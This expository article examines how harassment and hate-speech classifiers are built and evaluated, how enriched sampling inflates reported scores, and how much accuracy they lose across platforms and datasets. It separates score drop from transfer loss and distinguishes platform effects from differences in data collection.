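# Whether harassment classifiers work across platforms, and how sampling shapes the results

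## Harassment classifiers and the data they learn from

A harassment classifier is a program that labels a piece of text as abusive or not, or gives it a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating greater confidence that the text is abusive. Platforms use classifiers to decide what to hide or send to a human moderator, and researchers use them to count abuse in collections too large to read. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The service closes on 31 December 2026.

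Most classifiers learn to detect abuse from posts that people have labelled by hand. A classifier's output therefore depends on what the labellers considered abusive and on which posts someone chose for them to label.

### What counts as abuse

Researchers use several words for online abuse, often interchangeably, and "harassment" is the loosest. Pew Research Center's *Online Harassment 2017* (2017), a survey of American internet users, counted six behaviours as harassment: offensive name-calling, purposeful embarrassment, stalking, physical threats, sexual harassment, and harassment over a sustained period. These range from name-calling, which can take a single message, to stalking, which takes many. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a classifier in current use, defines harassment broadly and rather circularly as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards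 any target".

Hate speech is narrower than harassment because it depends on the target's identity. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that attacks or demeans a person or group because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. In OpenAI's example, hateful content about chess players is harassment because chess players are not a protected group, but the same content about a nationality would be hate.

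A comment can be toxic without targeting anyone. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this public definition required both conditions, but Jigsaw's annotation scheme let labellers mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone.

Cyberaggression is the use of digital media to intentionally harm another person. Cyberbullying is usually defined as cyberaggression that is repeated over time and involves an imbalance of power. *Detection of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (Hosseinmardi, Mattson and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of such an imbalance, such as a group targeting one user or a popular user targeting a less popular one.

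Psychologists dispute the last two parts of this definition, repetition and a power imbalance. Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues (2024), in *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences*, note that a bully can post one humiliating image that others repeatedly forward, and that anonymity lets people with no particular power attack others. Their definition drops both conditions and covers any aggressive or bullying behaviour by electronic means, which is close to what the Instagram researchers call cyberaggression.

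How a message is labelled depends heavily on the definition. *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter, 2020) includes a Twitter thread that its labellers saw, in which two friends trade insults as a joke. The last tweet reads "FUCK YOU TOO BITCH". It is rude, so it plausibly counts as toxic, and its language is certainly aggressive. The thread also contains repeated aggression. But it is not cyberbullying, because neither friend means harm or has power over the other. A program that scores each text on its own, as Perspective does, would give the tweet the same score if a stranger had sent it to a frightened teenager.

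Conversely, suppose six classmates write "nobody asked" under every photo one girl posts for a month. Each comment is barely rude, but together they meet all three parts of the definition.

These cases are common. Ziems and colleagues took tweets that an existing classifier had flagged as aggressive and had three crowd workers judge each one. The workers found aggressive language in 74.8% of the tweets, harmful intent in 16.1% and repetition in 6.6%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for cyberbullying, reporting 0.7% of all the tweets in one place and 10.5% of the aggressive ones in another, which would be about 8% of the total. On Instagram, Hosseinmardi and colleagues treated each post and its comments as a single unit, called a session, for labelling. They picked 998 sessions with many negative words and asked five people about each. In about 48% of the sessions, at most two of the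 five saw cyberbullying.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* that many studies treat cyberbullying as offensive or toxic content in a single post, which cannot show repetition. Yi and Zubiaga (2022) reviewed ten available cyberbullying datasets and found only three that both used sessions and applied a rigorous definition. A dataset's name is therefore weak evidence of what its labels mean, and two datasets with the same name may label the same post differently.

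### From a platform to a score

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built the dataset in *Ex Machina* to find out how common personal attacks are on the talk pages of English Wikipedia, where editors discuss articles and one another. The dataset is a good one to follow from beginning to end because they recorded each step and took more care than most.

Their population, meaning everything they wanted to make a claim about, was 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, excluding automated and administrative messages. They rebuilt these comments from each page's edit history. A copy of the pages as they stood would have missed many attacks, since editors tend to delete them quickly.

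The researchers could not label all 63 million comments by hand, so they used two selection rules, or conditions for including an item in the dataset. First, they drew 37,611 comments at random to get a representative sample. The prevalence of attacks, meaning the share of comments that were attacks, was 0.9%. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. This was an enriched sample, meaning one chosen so that abuse is more common in it than in the population, and its prevalence was 16.9%. In the combined dataset, 11.7% of comments were attacks, thirteen times the rate in the random sample.

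At least ten crowd workers who had passed a short test judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about the 4,053 workers and concede that Wikipedia's own editors might judge the comments differently.

The comments were then split at random into training, development and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1. A classifier learns from the training set, its makers adjust its settings using the development set, and the test set is held back until the end to score it on new comments. But a random split gives all three sets the same mixture of ordinary and blocked users, and the same labellers' habits. Because the test data share any peculiarities of the training data, the test cannot reveal them.

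These classifiers were word-count models, the oldest of three types that recur in this literature. They count words or fragments of words in a text and give each a weight, which is positive if the word or fragment tends to appear in abusive posts. Fragments of one to five characters worked better than whole words for Wikipedia, probably because creatively misspelled swear words still contain some of the same fragments. The best version fed the counts into a small neural network and reached an AUC of 96.6 out of 100, meaning it had a 96.6% chance of scoring a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment.

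Fine-tuned encoders are the second type. The standard example is BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. Google trained it to fill in missing words in a large amount of ordinary text, so that it represents a word differently depending on the words around it. Other researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled posts. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They may give a model a definition of harassment and ask it to label a post, or they may use a model that has had extra training on written instructions, sometimes including moderation tasks. A prompted model may need no labelled training posts for the task, but researchers still need a labelled test set to measure how well it works, and someone has to choose the posts in that set.

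A better model cannot recover information missing from the text. When Ziems and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the wording alone, its F1 scores were 83.5% for detecting aggression, 46.7% for harmful intent and 9.4% for repetition.

### What the scores mean

A classifier that returns numbers needs a threshold above which a text counts as abusive. Wulczyn and colleagues set theirs at 0.425, the point at which, on randomly sampled comments, wrongly flagged comments were as numerous as missed attacks. Their published error rates, applied to 100,000 comments of which 0.9% are attacks, give these counts:

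| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Not an attack | 333 | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks, here 567 / 900, or 0.63. Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, also 567 / 900 here because the threshold produces equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that get flagged, here 333 / 99,100, or about 0.0034. That is about one harmless comment in 300, yet more than a third of flagged comments are harmless because harmless comments far outnumber attacks. Precision therefore changes with the prevalence of attacks, even when the classifier stays the same.

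F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. In the table, the F1 for attacks is 0.63. The F1 for the harmless class, which treats "not an attack" as the thing to be found, is 0.997. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, here 0.81. A paper could therefore report an F1 of either 0.63 or 0.81 for the same classifier on the same comments, and papers do not always make clear which version they use.

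Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is the least informative of these numbers when abuse is rare. It is 99.3% in the table, but a program that never flags anything would get 99.1%, with a recall of zero and a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

### Why so few datasets are random samples

The second Wikipedia sample, drawn from blocked users, was added because the random sample of 37,611 comments contained only about 340 attacks. A 3:1:1 split would leave about 200 of them for training, which is very little variety for a classifier that has to detect insults absent from its training data. About 68 would go into the test set, and a recall of 0.63 measured on 68 attacks has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way.

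If a share *p* of the items is abusive, a team must label about 1/*p* items to find one abusive example. Ziems and colleagues paid three workers 12 cents each per Twitter thread, and the median time was 61 seconds, so labelling one item costs 36 cents and takes about three minutes of work. At the 0.9% prevalence of the random Wikipedia comments, finding one attack means labelling about 111 items, which takes more than five and a half hours. At the 16.9% prevalence of the blocked users' comments, it means labelling about six items, which takes 18 minutes. Finding 1,000 attacks would cost about $40,000 with the random comments and $2,100 with the blocked users' comments. These sums are rough because the price and the prevalence come from different projects, but the ratio of about 19 to 1 holds at any price per label.

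Sessions take even more work to label, because the labeller has to read the whole conversation. The Instagram sessions averaged about 64 comments each. This work probably helps explain why the three datasets that met both of Yi and Zubiaga's criteria contain only 970, 2,218 and 4,813 sessions.

To find enough abuse to train a classifier, researchers search for swear words, keep only posts with many comments, follow users with a record of abuse, or label the posts that an older classifier flags. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public training datasets and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive. They estimate that the true rate on platforms is probably under 1%, depending on the community, and call nearly all of the datasets "radically unrepresentative". Two datasets from gaming forums, collected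 without searching for abuse, contained about 1% abusive content.

Enrichment is a sensible way to spend a labelling budget, and a classifier trained only on a random sample would often be worse. But the score becomes misleading when researchers also take the test set from the enriched data and quote the result as if it measured performance on a platform. For any published harassment classifier, this leaves open whether it works on a target platform other than the source platform that supplied its labelled training posts, and whether its reported score reflects performance even on the source platform.

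## How much accuracy is lost on another platform

Suppose a classifier trained on posts from platform A scores 0.85 on held-out posts from A and 0.60 on labelled posts from platform B. If a classifier trained on B's own posts scores only 0.65 on the same test from B, then only 0.05 of the 0.25 drop comes from training on a different platform. The other 0.20 comes from B's test being harder, perhaps because the abuse there is subtler or the labellers disagreed more.

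Score drop is the fall from a classifier's score on its own test set to its score on another, here 25 points. Transfer loss is how much worse a classifier trained on the source platform does on the target's data than one trained on the target itself, here 5 points. If S(A→B) is the score of a classifier trained on A and tested on B, then:

score drop = S(A→A) − S(A→B) = 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25

transfer loss = S(B→B) − S(A→B) = 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05

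The drop minus the loss is S(A→A) − S(B→B), or 0.20. This is the difference between two scores, each from a classifier tested on the platform it was trained on. The difference can also be negative. If B's test is easier than A's, a classifier trained on A can score higher on B than on A and still do worse on B than one trained there.

A moderation team on B deciding whether to pay for its own labels should look at transfer loss, which is roughly how much those labels would improve the score. The score drop matters more to someone who has read "0.85" in a paper and wants to know what to expect on B. Either way, a score of 0.60 may be too low to be useful.

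Transfer loss depends on how good the local classifier is, so a target platform with only a few hundred labelled posts may show a small or even negative loss because its local classifier is weak. The local classifier has also learned from posts chosen by the same selection rule and labelled by the same people as the test set, which gives it an advantage that may have little to do with the platform.

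### Reading a grid of scores

To measure drops and losses, researchers usually take several labelled datasets, train a classifier on each and test every classifier on every dataset. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, did this with BERT and four sets of tweets. Three of the sets go by the names of their makers: Waseem and Hovy's has labels for racism and sexism, Davidson's for hate speech and offensive language, and Founta's for hateful and abusive language. The fourth, OLID, has labels for offensive language in general. Swamy and colleagues reduced all of these labels to abusive or not abusive and got these macro-F1 scores:

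| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.876 | 0.530 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
| Davidson | 0.693 | 0.935 | 0.916 | 0.685 |
| Founta | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.934 | 0.745 |
| OLID | 0.627 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.774 |

Comparing scores along a row gives score drops, and comparing them down a column gives transfer losses. The Founta classifier falls from 0.934 on its own tweets to 0.745 on OLID, a drop of 19 points. But a classifier trained on OLID gets only 0.774 on OLID, so the transfer loss is 3 points. The OLID classifier scores 14 points higher on the Founta tweets than on its own data, but still 2 points lower than the Founta classifier scores on them.

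Some losses are large. The Waseem and Hovy classifier loses 41 points on the Davidson tweets, more than its score drop of 35.

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a review of this literature, summarised the grid as drops of 2 to 30 points, and *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) still gives that range. But the changes in score in the grid range from a drop of 35 points to a rise of 14.

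The average drop is more trustworthy than any single drop. Across all twelve transfers, the mean score drop and the mean transfer loss are both 18 points. They are equal because each dataset serves three times as the source and three times as the target, so the differences in difficulty cancel out. If a paper gives only the average drop over a complete grid, that is also the average transfer loss.

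Those 18 points have nothing to do with moving between platforms, since all four datasets come from Twitter.

### Transfers between platforms

Karan and Šnajder (2018), in *Cross-Domain Detection of Abusive Language Online*, had already built a larger grid from nine English datasets, with sources including Twitter, Wikipedia and the comment sections of news sites. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), a type of word-count model, so they could see which words it relied on. Four of the datasets consist of Wikipedia comments and have some comments in common, so Karan and Šnajder drew no conclusions from transfers among those four.

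Across the remaining sixty transfers, F1 for the abusive class averages 0.24, compared with 0.67 for local classifiers on the same tests, a mean loss of 43 points. This is more than double the 18-point loss on Swamy and colleagues' tweets, but the change of platform may not explain the whole difference. The 43-point loss comes from an SVM, which is a weaker model than the BERT model behind the 18-point loss. The 18-point loss is also measured in macro-F1, which falls less easily because half of it comes from the harmless class, which is usually easier to classify correctly.

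Results vary a lot between pairs of platforms, and some are easy to misread. A classifier trained on comments from the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* scored 0.82 on comments from that paper and 0.42 on comments from Fox News. But a classifier trained on Fox News comments scored only 0.49 on them, so the transfer loss was 7 points, and with 306 test comments a gap of that size could be due to chance.

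The newspaper classifier lost little accuracy on the Fox News comments because the local classifier was itself only slightly better than flagging every comment. About 28% of the comments are hateful, so flagging all of them would give a precision of 0.28, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.44. The newspaper classifier did slightly worse than that, so the small loss doesn't show that the classifier transfers well.

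A classifier can also score higher on a new platform than on its original one and still do worse than a classifier trained on the new platform. One trained on about 15,000 social media posts labelled for aggression scored 0.55 on its own dataset and 0.70 on the *Globe and Mail* comments, which was still 12 points below a classifier trained on those comments.

Karan and Šnajder found the largest loss in the grid when they trained a classifier on the largest dataset, about 160,000 Wikipedia comments, and tested it on the *Globe and Mail* comments. Its F1 was 0.05, while the local classifier, trained on fewer than 850 comments, scored 0.82. They concluded that a small dataset from the right domain beats a very large one from the wrong domain, which is clearly true for this pair. But 63% of the newspaper comments count as abusive, because Karan and Šnajder included any comment that at least one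 labeller had rated even mildly toxic. Flagging every comment would have scored about 0.77, so the local classifier did only slightly better than that.

Results on cyberbullying datasets are similarly uneven. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (Larochelle and Khoury, 2020) compared eight datasets using a recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time. Only one dataset, from the question-and-answer site Formspring, is explicitly labelled for cyberbullying. The others cover insults, hate speech, toxicity and personal attacks on Twitter, Wikipedia, a news comment system, an unnamed social network and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. None of the classifiers looked for repetition or a power imbalance, so the results provide little evidence about cyberbullying in the strict sense.

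Larochelle and Khoury found that precision or recall could fall by as much as 0.8 when a classifier was tested on another dataset. This is a score drop, which can overstate or understate the transfer loss. Their classifier trained on the Davidson tweets had a recall of 0.98 on those tweets and 0.14 on the news comments, a drop of 84 points. But the classifier trained on the news comments had a recall of only 0.57 on them, so the transfer loss was 43 points. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets had a recall of 0.78 on those tweets and 0.11 on Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, a drop of 67 points. The classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments had a recall of 0.93 on them, so the transfer loss was 82 points.

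Precision and recall can also move in opposite directions. Larochelle and Khoury trained a classifier on the Wikipedia personal attacks that Wulczyn and colleagues had labelled. It found 78% of the bullying on Formspring, while a classifier trained on Formspring itself found 57%. But its precision was only 26%, compared with 53% for the Formspring classifier. A Formspring moderator using the Wikipedia classifier would see more of the bullying but would also have to read about three harmless posts for each real case. A higher threshold might recover some of the lost precision.

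But a badly placed threshold explains only part of the losses. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, also varied widely in this grid. Fifty of the 56 transfers were between datasets with very little vocabulary in common, and their AUCs ranged from 0.55, which is close to guessing, to 0.95. Larochelle and Khoury concluded that nobody can predict how a classifier will do on a dataset that shares so little vocabulary with its training data.

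Several other results from these years are available only as score drops. Yin and Zubiaga report that Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) tested two neural networks on Twitter hate speech datasets other than their own and saw macro-F1 fall by more than 30 points. Gröndahl and colleagues did not use the same type of model in every test, so part of that fall may come from the models. Arango and colleagues (2020) found drops of about 30 points for two models that had been considered the best available, and traced part of the high starting scores to mistakes in the original experiments. An inflated score on the source makes the drop too large but does not affect the transfer loss, which is calculated without the source score.

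The cleanest comparison between two platforms may come from a 2018 Italian competition, which supplied Facebook comments and tweets with the same yes-or-no labels for hate speech. *Cross-Platform Evaluation for Italian Hate Speech Detection* (Corazza, Menini and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best Facebook system scored 0.83 on Facebook and 0.61 on Twitter, a drop of 22 points. The paper's own network, trained on the tweets, scored 0.80 on Twitter. If the Facebook system would have scored about the same had it been trained on tweets, then about 19 of the 22 points seem to be lost because it was trained on another platform. This estimate is rough because the two Twitter scores come from different systems.

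### When a classifier from elsewhere does as well

Only one of the 56 transfers in Larochelle and Khoury's grid had a higher F1 than the local classifier. On the Wikipedia toxicity data, the classifier trained on news comments had an F1 of about 0.70, against 0.66 for the local one. Its precision was higher (0.58 against 0.51) and its recall was lower (0.89 against 0.93).

The news classifier benefited from a dataset about eleven times as large as the Wikipedia one, and from the two datasets having very similar labels, including threats, insults, obscenity and attacks on identity. But in the reverse test, the Wikipedia classifier scored about 0.55 on the news comments, lower than the 0.67 scored by the classifier trained on those comments.

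Yin and Zubiaga also report that Caselli and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model on their own Twitter dataset, and that on a different set of hateful tweets it beat a model trained on that set. Caselli and colleagues attributed this to better labels and more data. The result shows that training on the target dataset can be the worse choice, but it does not test a change of platform because both datasets came from Twitter.

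Classifiers did transfer between platforms among three datasets that Wiegand and colleagues (2019) tested. Yin and Zubiaga report that classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments, the Founta tweets, and a collection of hostile messages drawn partly from Usenet discussion groups all had F1 scores above 0.70 on one another's data. Scores were around 0.60 or lower when the training or test data came from outside this group.

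Classifiers trained on a broad dataset seem to work better elsewhere than those trained on a narrow one. The largest test of this is Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models*, which used nine public English datasets and four kinds of model: BERT; ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT; an SVM; and fastText, a simple neural model built on word fragments. Models trained on datasets labelled "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" worked better on other datasets than models trained on those labelled "hate speech".

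Fortuna and colleagues then tried to predict the scores of 1,698 classifiers from the properties of the models and datasets, using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They found that a classifier had to do well on its own dataset before it could do well on others. The training and target categories and the share of words new to the classifier mattered about as much. These properties help predict scores, but the study does not prove that changing one of them would improve a classifier.

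A classifier that scores well on its own test set may still transfer poorly. In Swamy and colleagues' study, the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data scored 0.876 on its own test set but had the lowest score of any classifier on each of the other three. The OLID classifier scored only 0.774 on its own test set but transferred much better. *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, a later comparison that also used BERT, likewise found that training on the Founta tweets or OLID gave the most stable scores across test sets.

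Training on a large, broad dataset does not guarantee good transfer either. The broad Wikipedia dataset that transferred well in Wiegand and colleagues' tests is apparently the same one that produced an F1 of 0.05 on *The Globe and Mail*. Both the models and the target datasets differed between these results. It seems more accurate to describe a pair of datasets as compatible than to describe one dataset as generally good.

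Researchers sometimes offer a different kind of evidence, which is that one classifier can serve several platforms if its training data come from all of them. Corazza and colleagues tried this for Italian hate speech on four platforms. For each one they compared a network trained on that platform's data with a network trained on all four datasets:

| Platform | Macro-F1, own data | Macro-F1, all four | F1 for hate, own data | F1 for hate, all four |
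|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.702 | 0.708 | 0.424 | 0.432 |
| Facebook | 0.812 | 0.822 | 0.892 | 0.871 |
| WhatsApp | 0.754 | 0.796 | 0.694 | 0.739 |
| Twitter | 0.798 | 0.782 | 0.717 | 0.712 |

Only WhatsApp, which had the smallest dataset (1,640 messages), gained much. The Instagram difference means almost nothing, because the dataset has only 200 hateful messages, about 40 of which would have been in the test set. On Facebook, macro-F1 rose because the classifier got better at recognising harmless comments, although it got slightly worse at finding hate. Leaving out training messages longer than 280 characters raised the Twitter macro-F1 to 0.789, still below the 0.798 from training on tweets alone.

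Shahi and Majchrzak (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German*, also got their best results by combining platforms. They added posts from Twitter and the social network Gab to labelled YouTube comments and reached an F1 of 0.74 on English YouTube comments and 0.68 on German ones.

These results are useful for a team that already has some labels from its own platform. They do not measure transfer loss, because the training data included posts from the target platform. A classifier can do well on four platforms it was trained on and still fail on a fifth.

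### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The detailed grids from 2018 to 2021 cover SVMs, recurrent networks and early encoders, which are now mostly outdated, so their averages are not good estimates for a current language model. A prompted chatbot doesn't have a source platform in the same sense, since it may have learned from text from much of the web. The closest equivalent to transfer loss is the gap in performance between the chatbot and a classifier trained on the target platform's own labels, with both run on the same test set.

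Researchers still treat transfer between platforms as an open problem. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes poor performance on other datasets and platforms as a consistent finding. It also points out that hate can shift from explicit to implicit on any platform. Encoders separate explicit hate from harmless text fairly well, but they tend to place implicit hate among the harmless posts. A classifier may therefore perform poorly on a dataset where people attack each other without slurs, even if the data comes from the platform it was trained on.

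The most encouraging recent result comes from a related task, detecting violent posts. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) tested classifiers on a new dataset from three platforms and an older one from YouTube. Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on the other did only slightly worse than those trained and tested on the same one. The two sets of labels followed different instructions but captured similar concepts, which fits the pattern in the older successes. The new dataset has few violent posts, though, so its scores are uncertain. Violence may also be easier to define consistently than harassment, which depends heavily on the relationship between the people involved.

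A classifier's measured accuracy on a new platform also depends on the quality of the labels there. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) used a test set kept out of all training and tuning, which included 500 comments from the social network Weibo. Two people labelled each comment independently, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the cases where their baseline classifier disagreed with the human label. They attributed nearly six in ten to the classifier and about one in five to mistakes in the labels. Even with careful labelling, a noticeable share of a classifier's apparent errors on a new platform may therefore be labelling mistakes. Random labelling mistakes also lower the local classifier's score, so they should distort transfer loss less than the score drop.

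Accuracy loss is harder to measure for commercial moderation services. Their customers generally do not know which posts the company used for training, so there is no obvious baseline from which to measure a drop. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five services, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective. When moderating hate speech aimed at groups, the services flagged some harmless posts about those groups and let some hateful ones through. These mistakes matter to anyone who buys such a service for a new platform, but they are not necessarily a transfer loss, because a service could make the same mistakes on every platform.

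*Digital Guardians* (2025) comes closer to a test on a particular target. It ran GPT-4, Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation service on reader comments from German online newspapers. Perspective gives separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, none of which is quite hate speech. The researchers counted a comment as hate speech if its highest score passed a threshold. A comment that is merely profane can therefore count as hate speech, so a false alarm may reflect the difference between profanity and hate speech rather than a problem with how Perspective handles German newspaper comments.

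The same difficulty appears when the topic changes but the language stays the same. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) tested whether Polish models that are good at detecting harmful language in general can also detect misogyny. Without further training, they did not necessarily do so, even though the training data for one of them, Bielik-Guard, covered gender discrimination. The earlier training still helped once the models were trained further on the misogyny data. Bielik-Guard then did somewhat better than models with no earlier training on harmful language, and another safety classifier, HerBERT-Guard, gained much more.

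## Separating the platform from the way its data were collected

Researchers often put a transfer loss down to the difference between two platforms. The argument usually runs like this:

1. A classifier trained on data from platform A does worse on data from platform B than a classifier trained on B's own data.
2. A and B are different platforms.
3. Therefore the difference between the platforms causes the loss.

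The conclusion also requires that the two datasets differ in no other way that matters. This is nearly always false, because different teams usually collect and label them.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets, some of them from the Waseem and Hovy dataset. As Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues note in *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019), that dataset had only one labeller per tweet. The platform is one of at least five differences between the two sources:

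| | Wikipedia comments | Waseem and Hovy tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Wikipedia talk pages | Twitter |
| Selection rule | Random comments, plus comments by blocked users | Searches for slurs and terms about minorities, plus users who often use them |
| Label | Toxic | Racist or sexist |
| Labellers | Ten crowd workers per comment | One person per tweet |
| Common topics | Editing, sources, deletions | Islam, women in sport |

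Larochelle and Khoury found the largest loss of recall, 82 points, between these tweets and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Any of the differences in the table, or several together, could have caused it.

*Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets* presents a set of checks for finding such differences in data that someone else collected. The checks cover the size of each class, the posts' dates, authors and topics, how well the labellers agreed, and how a classifier trained on each dataset does on the others. The paper applies them to five English datasets, which differ considerably even though all come from Twitter. The oldest and newest tweets are about five years apart. One dataset is mostly about COVID-19 and China, while OLID leans towards American politics. In the Waseem and Hovy data, one account wrote nearly all of the racist tweets and two accounts wrote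 a large share of the sexist ones, so a classifier could score well on those tweets by learning how three people write.

The classifier trained on the COVID-19 tweets did worst on the other datasets, as one would expect from such a narrow topic. But the framework can't show how much of a drop in performance comes from topic, date or authors, because all three change at once. It also couldn't compare the labellers properly, since only one of the five datasets included their individual judgements.

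### What belongs to a platform

One way to decide whether a difference comes from the platform is to imagine the same team drawing random samples from both platforms in the same month and giving them to the same labellers. Any differences that remained would come from the platforms themselves.

Platforms would still differ in message length and reply structure if their data were collected the same way. A standard tweet has a limit of 280 characters, while a Wikipedia comment can run to several paragraphs and contain one insult in the middle of an ordinary argument about sources. An Instagram comment responds to a photo, and "nice outfit" may be a compliment or a sneer depending on the photo.

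Audience and slang are also properties of the platform. Members of a gaming server may mostly be friends, while commenters on a news site are mostly strangers. On Wikipedia, "vandal" is a routine word for someone who damages pages, so a classifier trained there may treat it differently from one trained on tweets.

Moderation is harder to assign to either the platform or the data collection. A platform's rules and the speed of its moderators determine which abusive posts stay up, but the date of collection determines how many of the others a researcher captures before they are deleted. When the framework's makers looked up the tweets in four of their English datasets, between 37% and 58% were gone, and abusive tweets had disappeared more often than harmless ones. Two teams could therefore get quite different samples of the same tweets by collecting them at different times.

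### Three kinds of shift

Probabilities can describe how datasets differ. Let *x* be a text and *y* its label, abusive or not. P(*x*) is how often a text occurs, P(*y*) is how common each label is, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of a label given the text.

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. For example, Wikipedia editors discuss deletions and copyright, while Twitter users discuss football. The same insult would count as abuse in both places, but a classifier trained on Wikipedia has few posts about football in its training data and may label harmless ones as abuse.

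In label shift, the share of abusive posts, P(*y*), changes, but abusive posts and harmless posts each look the same as before. For example, abuse might rise from 1% to 5% of a forum's posts while its moderators are on holiday, without any new kinds of insult.

Label shift also changes how likely a given text is to be abusive. Suppose "you're unbelievable" occurs in one in 100 abusive posts and one in 1,000 harmless ones. In a dataset that is half abusive, 91% of the posts containing the phrase are abusive. On a forum where 1% of posts are abusive, the figure is 9%. Even if the definition of abuse is the same in both, a classifier trained on the dataset will greatly overestimate the chance that a forum post containing the phrase is abusive.

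In concept shift, P(*y*|*x*) changes because people define abuse differently. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri et al., 2019), which introduced OLID, gives the example of a tweet celebrating the end of the "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE". The tweet insults nobody, but OLID counts all profanity as offensive. Under the Waseem and Hovy definition, the same tweet would be neither racist nor sexist.

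Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko divide the problem slightly differently. They use "selection bias" for differences in topic and in the share of abuse, which includes both covariate shift and label shift. They use "task formulation bias" for differences in definitions and labelling, which is concept shift.

Identifying the type of shift doesn't show whether the platform caused it. Covariate shift can come from what people talk about on a platform or from the words a researcher searched for. Label shift can come from lax moderation or from a sampling rule that over-represents abuse. Even concept shift can come from the platform, if labellers following the same guide see that an insult was exchanged between friends on one platform and between strangers on the other.

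### A large drop without a change of platform

If platform differences caused most of the large losses, a classifier should lose little when it is trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same platform. Swamy and colleagues' average loss of 18 points among Twitter datasets is evidence against this. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* reports a more extreme case, for a multilingual version of BERT trained on OLID and tested on MLMA, Ousidhoum and colleagues' dataset of English, French and Arabic posts. Both datasets consist of tweets.

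The table compares the classifier's macro-F1 with the score of a rule that simply flags every tweet, which follows from the share of offensive tweets in each test:

| Test set | Share offensive | Classifier | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLID, English | 28% | 0.795 | 0.22 |
| MLMA, English | 88% | 0.431 | 0.47 |
| MLMA, French | 80% | 0.366 | 0.44 |
| MLMA, Arabic | 73% | 0.254 | 0.42 |

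The score falls by 36 points between the two English tests, even though both use data from the same platform. On all three MLMA tests, the classifier does worse than the rule that flags everything.

The researchers call the 36 points the "dataset effect" and attribute it mainly to different labelling standards. OLID emphasises open profanity and insults, while MLMA includes a lot of indirect discrimination without swear words. This explanation is plausible, since Ousidhoum and colleagues classed 89% of their hostile English tweets as indirect. But the selection rules also differ. Half of OLID comes from searches for political terms, while MLMA began with searches for slurs and demeaning phrases. The share of offensive tweets is also three times as high in MLMA. The experiment measures the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show how much is due to labelling.

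The 36 points are also a score drop, and the transfer loss is probably much smaller. Classifiers trained on MLMA tweets as well as OLID scored only 0.51 to 0.54 on the English test, so adding the MLMA tweets gained them 8 to 11 points. None of these classifiers was trained on the English MLMA tweets alone, so they are only a rough substitute for a local classifier. Most of the remaining drop seems to come from MLMA being a harder test. Its labellers often disagreed, so no classifier could score very high on it. Krippendorff's alpha for the English tweets averaged 0.153 across the labelling tasks, compared with 0.45 for the Wikipedia attacks.

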